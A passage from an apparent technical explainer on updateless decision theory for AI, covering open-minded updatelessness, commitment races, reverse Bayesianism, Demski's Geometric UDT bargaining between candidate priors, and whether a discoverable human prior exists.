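It is also unclear whether learning the human prior counts as observation or computation. An AI would have to observe what people now believe, because that is a fact about their brains. The beliefs they would endorse after thinking through every argument are more like the result of a very long computation, although that computation starts from facts about the same brains. In the example with A and B, an AI that learned from interviews that people hold P1 would have made an observation, so it would keep doing B forever. If it instead worked out the same answer from a complete description of human minds already in its prior, it would switch to A. The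 people it serves would have no reason to want it to treat the two cases differently.

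## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to light

If neither P1 nor P2 is the human prior, the AI can't find it by shifting probability between them. It first has to think of a third candidate. Philosophers call this *awareness growth*, which means coming to conceive of a possibility rather than learning whether a known one is true. An agent that divides all its probability among the possibilities it knows has none left for a new one, and conditioning on evidence never raises a probability from zero.

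Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an updateless agent should replace its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities. The agent adopts the prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. It still doesn't condition on its observations. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses the name for a broader idea, in which the AI also revises its prior when it learns which known candidate is right.

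### Commitments made too early

The proposal came from a worry that AI systems will bind themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why they might. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash.

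Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect them to work. Each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, although they would do better as a group if they all thought longer first. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a reason to do it early.

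In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Many years later the AIs meet and end up in all-out war.

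The disagreement behind such a war could be small. Suppose a share x of some resource is worth x to the first AI, and the remainder is worth √(1 − x) to the second. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7 percent of the resource, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 percent. If the first AI considers the Nash solution fair and demands two thirds, a second AI that considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair will punish it over about five percent of the resource.

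### Open and closed minds

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps its plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but the plan may leave out something the agent now knows is important. The plan may even become impossible to follow, for instance if the agent discovers a rule of the game that forbids its next move. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could then switch to the closest plan that is still possible.

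An *open-minded* updateless agent reconsiders its plan. Let Aₜ be the set of possibilities it is aware of at time t, and let P_Aₜ be the prior it now thinks it should have started with over that set. The agent follows

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_t} \sum_{b} P_{A_t}(b \mid \pi)\, U(b)$$

where Πₜ contains the policies that agree with what it has already done. This is the ordinary updateless rule with a new prior, but it doesn't say how to find that prior. The three authors leave that to a separate theory.

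### Alice and the crazy predictor

Their main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. A *normal* predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and makes the best move for itself. It swerves if she would dare even after seeing it dare, and it dares if she would swerve. A *crazy* predictor dares whatever her policy is.

Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

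| What Alice does if the predictor dares | Result against a normal predictor | Result against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should swerve if p is above 1/10 and dare if it is below.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Instead it dares, and it then occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway, but if she is open-minded, she asks what p should have been at the start. If she decides on 1/2, daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

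If she decides on p = 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she sticks to her plan even though she will now crash. The predictor must be crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her daring and swerved. An updateful Alice would swerve at this point whatever p was, so every normal predictor would dare against her. Open-minded Alice accepts a crash in the rare crazy case to avoid losing to all the normal predictors, just as an updateless agent pays Omega after tails.

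### Exploiting an open mind

When the revised p is above 1/10, a normal predictor can exploit Alice. It foresees that its daring will make her think of crazy predictors and that she will then swerve, so it dares and she gets −1. If it had known that she would keep to her original plan, it would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best strategy is to increase the agent's awareness and the agent's new best policy does worse against that adversary than its old one. They evaluate both policies by the agent's revised view of the game. Closed-minded Alice isn't exploitable, but she crashes into every crazy predictor she meets.

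The paper defines two kinds of open-minded agent. The *ex-ante optimal* kind always follows the available policy that is best under its revised prior. The *unexploitable* kind does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. When p is 1/2, an ex-ante optimal Alice swerves, for an expected value of −1, while an unexploitable Alice dares, for an expected value of −5.

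No policy in this game is both optimal and unexploitable. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can gain by revealing something that changes the agent's mind, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but helps it on average across everyone it might have faced.

The paper favors the ex-ante optimal version on the grounds that the other puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. At p = 1/2 this is easy to accept, since swerving lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against a normal predictor and raises it by 9 against a crazy one. The choice is less clear near the threshold. At p = 0.11, she gains only 0.1 on average by swerving, and 89 percent of the time she meets a normal predictor, which exploits her.

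A commenter objected that this leaves the commitment race in place, because agents could now race to influence each other's priors. Someone could make a threat so outlandish that the victim had never considered it, and the victim would add it to their prior and give in. One of the authors replied that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too. Being open-minded only puts her in the position of a better-informed agent. It also lets an agent keep thinking of new possibilities without being stuck with a commitment it made in ignorance.

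The reply works if Alice revises p to the value it should have had. If she is so surprised to see a predictor dare that she sets p too high, she will give in to normal predictors more often than a well-informed agent would. The commenter also accepted that a prior of this kind is probably harder to influence than someone's ordinary beliefs, because behavior that the prior already covers won't change it.

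### A candidate missing from the list

Macé and colleagues don't discuss the human prior, but their idea can be applied to an AI whose designers left the right prior off the list of candidates. The risky plan has a 1 percent chance of failure under P1 and a 30 percent chance under P2. Suppose people put the chance at 12 percent. The plan gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails, so its expected value to them is 88 − 120 = −32. An AI that settled for the candidate with the nearest figure would choose P1 and go ahead with the plan.

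Letting the AI update on which candidate is right doesn't solve this, because both are wrong. An open-minded AI could add the missing candidate, P3, as soon as it thought of P3 or somebody described it. It would then judge the plan as if P3 had been on the list from the beginning.

Awareness growth alone doesn't give the AI a reason to drop P2 when it learns that people hold P1, since it already knew about both. One of the 2023 authors commented under Demski's post that the original idea was to revise the prior after thinking of new possibilities, or after reflecting on how priors should be set. An AI that was open-minded only in this sense could add P3 to a fixed mixture, discover that people hold P3, and still leave the weights unchanged.

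It could also be exploited, much as Alice was. In the earlier choice between A and B, an AI with a fixed mixture always did B when the candidates counted every branch in full, because its value of 300 under P2 outweighed its −100 under P1. Someone who wants it to do A describes a new candidate under which B is worth −10,000. If the AI gives this candidate a weight of w and divides the rest equally between P1 and P2, B is worth

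$$100(1-w) - 10{,}000\,w$$

in each branch, which is negative when w is above about one percent. The AI will then do A even if it finds that people hold P2 and would value B at 300. Nobody has to believe the new candidate for this to work, so the manipulator doesn't need to change what people think.

An AI that updates on which candidate is right is less vulnerable, because it can drop the false one after studying people. Until then, a candidate with extreme stakes can still keep it from doing B. A manipulator who keeps supplying such candidates might delay it for a long time.

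The AI might want to protect itself by refusing to consider new candidates. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded only for certain reasons. Staying open-minded might take more computation, or the agent might expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. Other agents might also treat it better if its policy were fixed. An AI surrounded by manipulators could have the last two reasons, but if it stopped considering new candidates too early, it would go ahead with the risky plan.

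Designers could instead reserve some weight for "none of these" from the beginning. When a commenter suggested that Alice should allow for her model being incomplete, one of the authors agreed that this could prevent some bad commitments. Alice would still have to decide what to do once she thought of a specific new hypothesis. With the human prior, the AI also can't calculate a policy's expected utility under "some other prior" without knowing what probabilities that prior contains, so the designers would have to make up a value.

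### How much weight should a new possibility get?

Alice's choice depends on whether p is above 1/10, and the choice between A and B can depend on whether w is above one percent. The best-known rule for setting such weights is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the probabilities of the old possibilities to stay in the same ratios when new possibilities are added.

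In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines that you give probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then acquire the concept of a leftist. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to preserve the ratios between the original three probabilities. If you give "leftist" a probability of 1/4, the others become 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16. If you give it 1/2, they become 3/24, 2/24 and 7/24. The rule doesn't determine which probability to give "leftist". It also doesn't help Alice, who started with only one kind of predictor in mind and so has no ratio to preserve.

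Another of Pettigrew's arguments shows that the new possibility should at least get some weight. Suppose you began with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three views and kept those probabilities after realising that Jan might be a leftist. You would be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, which return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. Together the bets can never make you money, and you lose £3 if Jan is a leftist.

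Preserving the ratios can also give the wrong answer. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule avoids this. In her best-known case, which Pettigrew retells, you are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob" and "a tenant" each have a probability of 1/2. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must each keep the same ratio to "the landlord", their probabilities stay equal, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero.

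A new possibility can also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and who concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, and an affair now seems less likely relative to the two simply being good friends. Similarly, suppose an AI's interviews about the human prior favor P1 over P2, and then it occurs to the AI that people may have been telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. P2 should become more likely relative to P1, although the AI has no new interviews.

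Defenders of the rule could say that awareness first grows with the ratios intact, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing seems to prompt the second step. They conclude that there is no general way to say which beliefs should stay the same when awareness grows.

Others are more optimistic. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that the agent first work out how its old possibilities correspond to its new ones, and then assign probabilities. A reformulated version of the rule can then handle cases like the singer in the shower, though Roussos calls the proposal partial. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesianism does not need to be amended, because awareness growth is an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart.

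Pettigrew examines six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and finds that they support three different rules when extended to awareness growth. One of these rules allows any new probabilities, while another is implausibly strict. He thinks the arguments apply only as long as a person's prior keeps its authority for them. It tends to lose that authority when they realise they would have chosen a different prior if they had known about the new possibility. This is close to the test open-minded agents use. However, Pettigrew doesn't think any norm determines when a prior should lose its authority, and the designers of an AI would still have to give it a rule for this.

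The choice of rule would affect how easy the AI is to manipulate. Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to divide probability equally again when one possibility turns out to be two. If you learn that liberals are either ordoliberals or classical liberals, you might move from 1/3 for each of three views to 1/4 for each of four, which doubles the probability of "liberal" relative to "conservative". Suppose an AI did this with its candidate priors, and someone pointed out four slightly different versions of P1, each giving B a value of −100. The five candidates would get 1/5 each, B would be worth −80 + 60 = −20 in each branch, and the AI would switch to A. Reverse Bayesianism would prevent this by keeping P1 and P2 at equal weight, but it would also stop the AI from giving P2 more weight relative to P1 when it realised that the interviews were unreliable.

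## Bargaining between candidate priors

A candidate prior with extreme stakes can determine what an AI with a fixed mixture does, even when the AI knows that people hold a different prior. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) proposes a way to prevent this while still having the AI choose one policy at the start. The AI applies a formula that economists use for bargains between people, treating the candidate priors as the parties. If the parties can't agree on anything better, the AI does what an updateful agent would do. Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor had both suggested using such a formula to Demski.

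### The bargaining rule

The formula is the Nash bargaining solution, which one of the two warring AIs in Kokotajlo's example used to judge what was fair. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer on Garrabrant's work, describes the steps. Each party works out what it would get without an agreement, discards every option that would leave it worse off, and measures its gain from each remaining option. The parties then multiply their gains for each option they both kept and choose the option with the highest product.

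Suppose Alice and Bob would earn $10 each by working alone. Together they could follow a plan that pays Alice $12 and Bob $30, one that pays them $20 and $18, or one that pays them $50 and $5. Bob rejects the last plan because he would do better alone. Multiplying Alice's gain over working alone by Bob's gives 2 × 20 = 40 for the first plan and 10 × 8 = 80 for the second, so they choose the second, although the first pays more in total. Measuring Bob's pay in yen would multiply both products by the same number and leave the choice unchanged, so the rule can handle parties whose utilities have no common scale.

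Applied to candidate priors, the rule is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \prod_{i} \left( E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi] - E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi_b] \right)$$

where π_b is the fallback policy. Demski also gives a version in which each gain has the candidate's initial probability wᵢ as an exponent:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \prod_{i} \left( E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi] - E_{P_i}[U \mid \pi_b] \right)^{w_i}$$

As the fallback, Demski suggests either an updateful agent that follows evidential decision theory or an agent that picks a candidate at random, weighted by current probability, and acts on it. Either way, a candidate gains influence over the fallback as the evidence for it grows. His guarantee that no candidate does worse than it would with an updateful AI holds only if the AI rejects any policy that leaves a candidate worse off than the fallback would.

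### Puppies and rainbows with a fallback

In the nosy version of Demski's example, the fallback is to make whatever people value, which is worth 90 by the puppy hypothesis and 100 by the rainbow hypothesis. Let x be the share of puppies among what the AI makes in rainbow-world, and y the share of rainbows among what it makes in puppy-world. The gains over the fallback are then

$$90(x-y) \quad \text{and} \quad 100(y-x)$$

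for the puppy and rainbow hypotheses respectively. Whenever one is positive the other is negative, so no trade helps both. Always making rainbows means that x is 0 and y is 1, which gives gains of −90 and 100. The bargain excludes this policy, although a fixed mixture with even odds would choose it.

The choice between actions A and B works the same way. Let x be the chance that the AI does B if people hold P1, and y the chance that it does A if they hold P2. If every branch has full weight under both candidates, the gains are 100(y − x) for P1 and 300(x − y) for P2. Always doing B (x = 1, y = 0) means a loss of 100 for P1, so the AI can't do it.

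Both gains are zero whenever x equals y, so the formula ties the fallback with other policies, including the policy of making whatever people *don't* value. The AI therefore needs an extra instruction to keep to the fallback in a tie. If each hypothesis gives even slightly less weight to the other world than to its own, making what people don't value produces a loss under both hypotheses, and the tie disappears.

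Demski says the puppy-maximiser might make some rainbows in exchange for some puppies from the rainbow-maximiser. In his example they would only break even. They could gain from trading in an invented variant, not Demski's, where puppy-world has better conditions for making rainbows and rainbow-world for making puppies, so that each good is worth twice as much when the AI makes it in the other world.

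| Policy | Value by the puppy hypothesis | Value by the rainbow hypothesis | Gains over the fallback | Score under a 50-50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make whatever people value (fallback) | 90 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 95 |
| Make whatever people don't value (full exchange) | 180 | 200 | 90 and 100 | 190 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 300 | −90 and 200 | 150 |
| Always make puppies | 270 | 0 | 180 and −100 | 135 |

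Full exchange has the largest product, 9,000. An AI using a fixed mixture with even odds would also choose it, but one that updated on people's values would not.

But if people in fact value puppies, this AI fills their universe with rainbows, an outcome Demski called a catastrophe when a fixed mixture produced it. Here, though, people who value puppies and care about them in both worlds would have agreed to the exchange. Bargaining protects each candidate's own estimate of how well things go across all the branches, but it doesn't guarantee that people get what they value in the one world they see.

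### The fair prior and the honest prior

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. Demski points out that such a policy also maximises expected utility under some prior, so an AI that follows it still satisfies the updateless rule. He calls this the *fair* prior. The *honest* prior consists of the probabilities the designers actually believe, and the AI uses it to work out the fallback.

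For two parties with different beliefs, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. With the Nash rule, we can work out what the weights are. If candidate i gains gᵢ from the chosen policy, a small extra gain d raises the product by a proportion of d/gᵢ. The policy therefore also maximises a sum in which each candidate's weight is proportional to

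$$\frac{w_i}{g_i}$$

A candidate that has gained little gets more weight in the fair prior than in the honest one. In the exchange example, the gains are 90 and 100, so the puppy hypothesis gets 10/19, or about 53 percent, instead of 50.

When no trade is possible, the gains are zero and this formula doesn't work, but a fair prior still exists. In Demski's nosy example, it again gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19. All four policies then score about 94.7, including always making rainbows. In the choice between A and B, P1's fair weight is 75 percent, the threshold at which a fixed mixture stops always doing B. Because the policies tie, designers who gave the AI only the fair prior and told it to maximise expected utility might still get the all-rainbow universe, so the AI also needs the fallback to break the tie.

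In Demski's nosy example, the fallback scores slightly lower on the honest prior than always making rainbows does. He accepts the lower score so that the AI can't completely ignore the right hypothesis.

Demski describes the proposal as compatible with the standard axioms of expected utility, which is true of the chosen policy but not of the rule that chooses it. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. If getting the item is worth 1 to either person, handing it to one of them gives a utility product of 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin gives ½ × ½ = ¼. The Nash rule therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser never has this preference, because they value the toss halfway between the two outcomes. With equal weights on the two people, all three options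 are worth ½, so the toss only ties for best.

Even with fixed starting weights, the AI can give some candidates more weight as it learns. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* shows that a Pareto-optimal machine must choose actions by weighting each party according to how well that party predicted what the machine has observed. If P1 gave a finding a probability of 0.8 and P2 gave it 0.2, equal weights become four to one. According to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the weights stay the same when the parties have the same beliefs and differ only in their utilities.

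This explains why an AI with a fixed mixture sometimes doesn't change its behavior after learning about people. If P1 and P2 assigned the same probability to the finding that people hold P1, the finding doesn't change their weights and the AI keeps doing B. If P1 instead assigned it 90 percent and P2 assigned it 10 percent, B would be worth −90 + 30 = −60 after the finding, and the AI would do A. Bargaining can change the starting weights, but it can't make a finding favor one candidate over another if both assigned it the same probability.

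### Five muggings

Demski first tried bargaining in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, as a way for an agent to pay Omega some of the time. Omega makes its offer five times, all based on one coin toss, and the agent starts with $500, just enough to pay every time. The two bargaining parties are the heads branch and the tails branch. Demski assumes that each would get nothing if they failed to agree, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

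| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent's best choice is to pay twice. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, because each payment adds the same $4,950 to its expected wealth. The bargaining agent stops after two because each payment takes a larger share of what it has left after tails. If it started with $5,000, it would pay every time.

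A commenter pointed out that the size of the stakes alone seems to produce this result, so a single mugging with higher stakes would produce it too. Demski agreed that the bargaining idea doesn't depend on repeating the offer.

It does depend on the fallback of zero. An updateful agent refuses Omega and keeps its $500, so if we use the fallback that Demski proposed a year later, n payments give gains of $10,000n after heads and −$100n after tails. Every payment leaves the agent worse off after tails, so it never pays. The underlying problem, which Demski had already noticed in 2024, is that the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch in return. He asked readers to imagine that the payments were part of some larger bargain.

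A second Omega could create a larger bargain of this kind by making the opposite offer on the same toss, asking for $100 after heads and paying $10,000 after tails. An agent that accepts both offers gains $9,900 however the coin lands. Without such an opposite offer, an agent that treats heads and tails as separate parties is no more willing to pay Omega than an updateful one.

Designers can avoid this by making P1 and P2 the only parties and keeping uncertainty about the coin within each prior. If the coin is fair under both priors, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under each, so the AI pays. The choice of parties therefore determines which facts the AI is updateless about, which the formula doesn't specify.

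### How a candidate can block a bargain

When P1 and P2 disagree about the coin, the choice of fallback matters even if they are the only parties. In the first section's example, paying Omega was worth $4,950 under P1 and −$49.50 under P2. Under a fully updateful fallback, the AI always refuses to pay. Suppose each candidate counts both branches and thinks people are equally likely to hold either prior. A policy of paying only if people hold P1 then costs P2 about $25 in expectation. If the AI may not leave any candidate worse off than under that fallback, it has to refuse, even after it finds that people hold P1 and would have liked the bet.

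The lizards do even better. Demski had hoped that bargaining might justify mostly ignoring Lizard World as "too greedy", and the fair prior does give less weight to a party with large gains. But the lizards reward updateful behavior, which an updateful fallback already provides. Any policy that pays Omega on Earth would therefore make Lizard World worse off, so the agent refuses to pay. It refuses even if the lizards offer only $1 and Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, whereas an ordinary updateless agent with the same prior would pay.

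A better fallback for designers with two candidate priors would be an AI that updates only on which prior is the human one. Without bargaining, this AI pays Omega if people hold P1 and refuses if they hold P2. Bargaining would then change its behavior only where a change could be an improvement under both priors, as in the exchange example. Even with bargaining, the designers would have to decide in advance which facts the fallback updates on.

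### Zeros and double losses

A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. As a result, the formula, taken literally, picks the policy that is worthless to everyone, even in Demski's first example, where each hypothesis cares only about its own world. Making whatever people don't value gives losses of 90 and 100, whose product, 9,000, is higher than any other policy's score. This is why *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* requires discarding options below the fallback before multiplying. The commenter also thought the problem could easily be assumed away, and in this example the added condition restores the right answer.

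The same commenter worried that the probability exponents would favor unlikely candidates when gains are below 1. The more probable candidate still has more influence, because the comparison between policies depends on how much the product changes. Doubling a candidate's gain multiplies the product by about 1.87 if its exponent is 0.9 and by about 1.07 if it is 0.1, whatever the initial gain. This holds even though 0.5 to the power of 0.1 is larger than 0.5 to the power of 0.9.

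Those exponents also help when one candidate is listed as several. Suppose P1 and P2 are dividing a resource, get nothing if they disagree, and value each share in proportion to its size. Without exponents, each gets half. If P1 is listed as four nearly identical candidates that all benefit from the same share, s, the product becomes s⁴(1 − s), and P1's side gets 80 percent. With exponents of 1/8 for each of the four and 1/2 for P2, that side's share returns to half. Demski says only that the exponents make the result *less* dependent on how the designers divide up the prior. They can't help when a division separates branches with different interests, such as heads and tails.

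Zero gains are harder to deal with, a weakness Demski raises himself. If two candidates are exactly opposed, neither can gain unless the other loses, so at least one factor in the product is zero for every permitted policy. Suppose the exchange example also included two candidates that care only about whether the AI builds a certain monument, one for it and one against. Exchanging puppies and rainbows would still give gains of 90 and 100, but the full product would be 90 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the exchange to the fallback.

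A commenter asked whether one such pair spoils the bargain for all the other candidates, so that they would do better if it were ignored. Demski thought so. Such pairs can arise in ordinary cases. The nosy puppy and rainbow hypotheses in his own example are exactly opposed, as are P1 and P2 when both count every branch in full. A single candidate that can't improve on the fallback has the same effect. Peitler's definition of a bargaining problem excludes such cases by requiring an available outcome that makes every party better off.

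The obvious repair is to exclude from the product any candidate that can't gain, while still forbidding policies that make that candidate worse off. In the monument example, the AI would then carry out the exchange and leave the monument as it was.

Designers could add the gains instead of multiplying them. Demski says he chose the Nash rule mostly out of habit and would consider others. Peitler recommends rescaling each party's utility so that the fallback is 0 and its best available outcome is 1, then choosing the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a coin toss never ranks strictly above both of its outcomes, and a party that gains nothing from an option doesn't cancel everyone else's gains. But the rule can give one party everything and another nothing beyond the fallback. It also can't rescale the utility of a candidate with no possible gain, so the designers would still have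 to set the opposed pair aside.

### Too many candidates

These repairs stop helping when the set of candidates is very broad. Demski's extreme case is a set in which every utility function has an exact opposite. He expects such sets to be common when designers generate hypotheses by machine learning. Any policy that improves on the fallback for one candidate then makes another worse off, so the AI does what an updateful agent would do.

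Demski's tentative answer is a "winning coalition", a subset of the candidates chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The AI's policy would need to be Pareto optimal only for the coalition. He doesn't say how to choose its members. LessWrong's page on the subject, which he last edited in May 2026, lists the 2023 proposal by Macé and colleagues and his own two posts, but no sequel. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes a related difficulty, that larger groups may split into factions that would rather make separate deals. It avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone acts alone unless all of them agree.

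A coalition can gain from bargaining only if it leaves out at least one member of each opposed pair. If P1 and P2 are such a pair, choosing between them is the decision the designers couldn't make. With thousands of candidates, the designers might settle for a coalition that has a 95 percent chance of including the human prior. In the other 5 percent of cases, the AI could trade away everything people care about, even after discovering which prior humans hold. Forbidding the AI to make excluded priors worse off than they would be under the fallback would prevent this, but it would also let any excluded prior block a bargain again.

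## Whether there is a human prior to find

Designers choosing between P1 and P2 assume that people have a prior and that the AI could discover it. The positions on fixing and updating the estimate first differ on what the AI would be discovering. The human prior could be a fact about people, a measure of how much they care about each possible world, or a standard they are still working out.

### A fact, a measure of caring or a standard

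If the human prior is a fact about people, an AI can estimate it the way it would estimate their average height, by collecting evidence and correcting its mistakes. Freezing the designers' first guess then looks as odd as freezing a guess about height. The argument for updating that uses two candidate priors treats the prior this way. The updating would also end, because an AI that had found the prior could be updateless from then on.

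Alternatively, the weights in a prior could express how much people care about each possible world, not how likely they think it is. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* includes the view that all possible worlds are real and that a world's probability is how much one cares about it. The human prior would then be part of human values and could not be accurate or inaccurate. Learning that the coin landed tails would be no reason to care less about the heads world, so someone who held this view could pay Omega every week without feeling foolish.

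An AI would still have to find out what people care about, so this view doesn't support freezing a guess. It does support keeping the prior fixed once the AI knows it, because using the AI's superior knowledge to "improve" the prior would replace people's values with different ones. The equal mixture could also be the human prior itself, if people's concern for different worlds lies halfway between P1 and P2.

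If the prior is a standard that people are still working out, their present beliefs are provisional. P1 and P2 could both accurately describe what people think today, and good arguments might still lead them to reject both. An AI should then keep revising its estimate as the arguments develop, with no fixed end date. The 2023 proposal for open-minded agents also allowed this kind of revision. One of its authors added, under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, that it could even lead an agent to adopt an "objective" prior, if the agent came to believe one exists.

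### Should the AI find the right prior itself?

Dai had already raised that possibility in a 2018 comment on *Policy Alignment*. If probabilities are objective, for instance because they measure "how real" each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior. Human beliefs would then be a first attempt by weaker reasoners. He might want the AI to learn and use his own probabilities only if probabilities are subjective. He was puzzled that Demski had left this out and discussed considerations that seemed less important to Dai.

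The objective view also has difficulties. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* points out that it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and that before we observe anything, we have no information about the process that decides this. *Probabilities are not the right concept* raises a similar doubt about everyday forecasts, arguing that a 10 percent chance of rain tomorrow does not refer to any tangible fact about the world. If there is no objective prior, an AI can't find one by becoming more intelligent.

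Even if a human prior exists, the AI can't search for it without standards for telling good arguments about priors from bad ones, and its designers have to supply those standards. If they supply human standards, the AI will look for the prior that people would accept after hearing the best arguments, which is close to what Demski wants. If they supply other standards, the AI may act confidently on a prior that people have no reason to trust. Dai's challenge is strongest against an AI that copies human beliefs uncritically.

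Demski's first reply was that an updateless policy can already provide for future arguments. Suppose people put the risky plan's chance of failure at 30 percent, but know of an unresolved dispute about how to set such probabilities. They see a 40 percent chance that careful thought will vindicate the optimists, in which case they would lower the figure to 1 percent. Otherwise they would raise it to about 49 percent, so the weighted average is still 30 percent.

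With the earlier stakes of 100 and −1,000, going ahead immediately is worth −230. Working through the dispute first, and going ahead only if the optimists are right, is worth 0.4 × 89 = 35.6. An AI with this fixed prior would therefore give up to 35.6 units of value to do the philosophy before deciding.

This works for arguments that people already think might persuade them, and that they would be right to find persuasive. A policy chosen beforehand may not cover an argument of a kind nobody had conceived of, which is a case of awareness growth.

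Treating arguments as evidence raises a further problem. The premises of a valid argument already imply its conclusion, so an ideal reasoner who accepted the premises would have accepted the conclusion from the start. Theories of realistic reasoners have to let a reasoner's probabilities change just because it has thought for longer. In one such theory, *logical induction*, an algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Freezing the algorithm after a finite time locks in any errors it has not yet removed. Demski's doubts about locking in a person's prior also applied to such a frozen state. He suspected that a better reply to Dai would say more about how far a person, given their prior, would trust other sets of beliefs.

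### Beliefs people hold and beliefs they endorse

People's beliefs may not add up to a single prior. Suppose a person puts a plan's overall chance of failure at 8 percent. Asked separately about the only three ways it could fail, which are mutually exclusive, they answer 6, 5 and 4 percent, for a total of 15. If success is worth 100 and failure −1,000, the plan is worth 92 − 80 = 12 at 8 percent and 85 − 150 = −65 at 15 percent. An AI could record all four answers accurately and still not know whether this person's prior favors the plan.

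*Policy Alignment* accepts that human probabilities are probably incoherent, and not only because people haven't worked out what follows from their beliefs. The AI would have to decide which parts are "irrational" and which are "real". It might trust the detailed answers over the quick one, for example, but it needs a standard for doing so. If it uses a standard the person would approve of, it is estimating the beliefs they endorse, which may differ from the ones they hold.

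Demski's second reply in the 2024 dialogue depends on this difference. The critic's advice to use "exactly our own prior" suits people who already endorse their prior as the correct one to be updateless about. Real people are still deciding which prior that should be, so the AI's uncertainty is about which beliefs they endorse.

The critic says this sounds like realism about probabilities. Demski agrees, but only in the sense in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is a realist about morality, and suggests the phrase "subjectively objective". Roughly, Yudkowsky holds that "right" refers to a standard that people's own moral reasoning points to. The standard doesn't exist independently of people, but they can be mistaken about what it requires. Similarly, a correct prior of this kind would depend on human standards of reasoning, and people could still be wrong about it.

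Accuracy alone can't determine which prior is correct. Once Omega's coin has landed tails, the most accurate possible distribution gives tails a probability of 1. Anyone who thinks the agent should still use even odds must therefore mean something other than accuracy by "correct". Demski suggests that a coin is fair if it naturally belongs to a sequence of tosses in which the proportion of heads seems to settle near half, with no other pattern that he could exploit with his limited intelligence.

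By this test, a distant digit of pi can be as fair as a coin for a person, but it may not be fair for an AI that can calculate it. The test therefore also has to specify whose limits count, and policy alignment in effect uses the person's.

Looking for endorsed beliefs makes the AI's task much harder. It can learn what people believe from interviews, but to learn what they would endorse, it has to predict how they would respond to arguments they haven't heard. Their responses might depend on the order of the arguments, and two people who heard the same arguments might still end up with different priors. If so, there may be no single human prior to find, and a mixture of priors would be a compromise between people instead of a reflection of the designers' ignorance.

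### Why behavior can't settle the question

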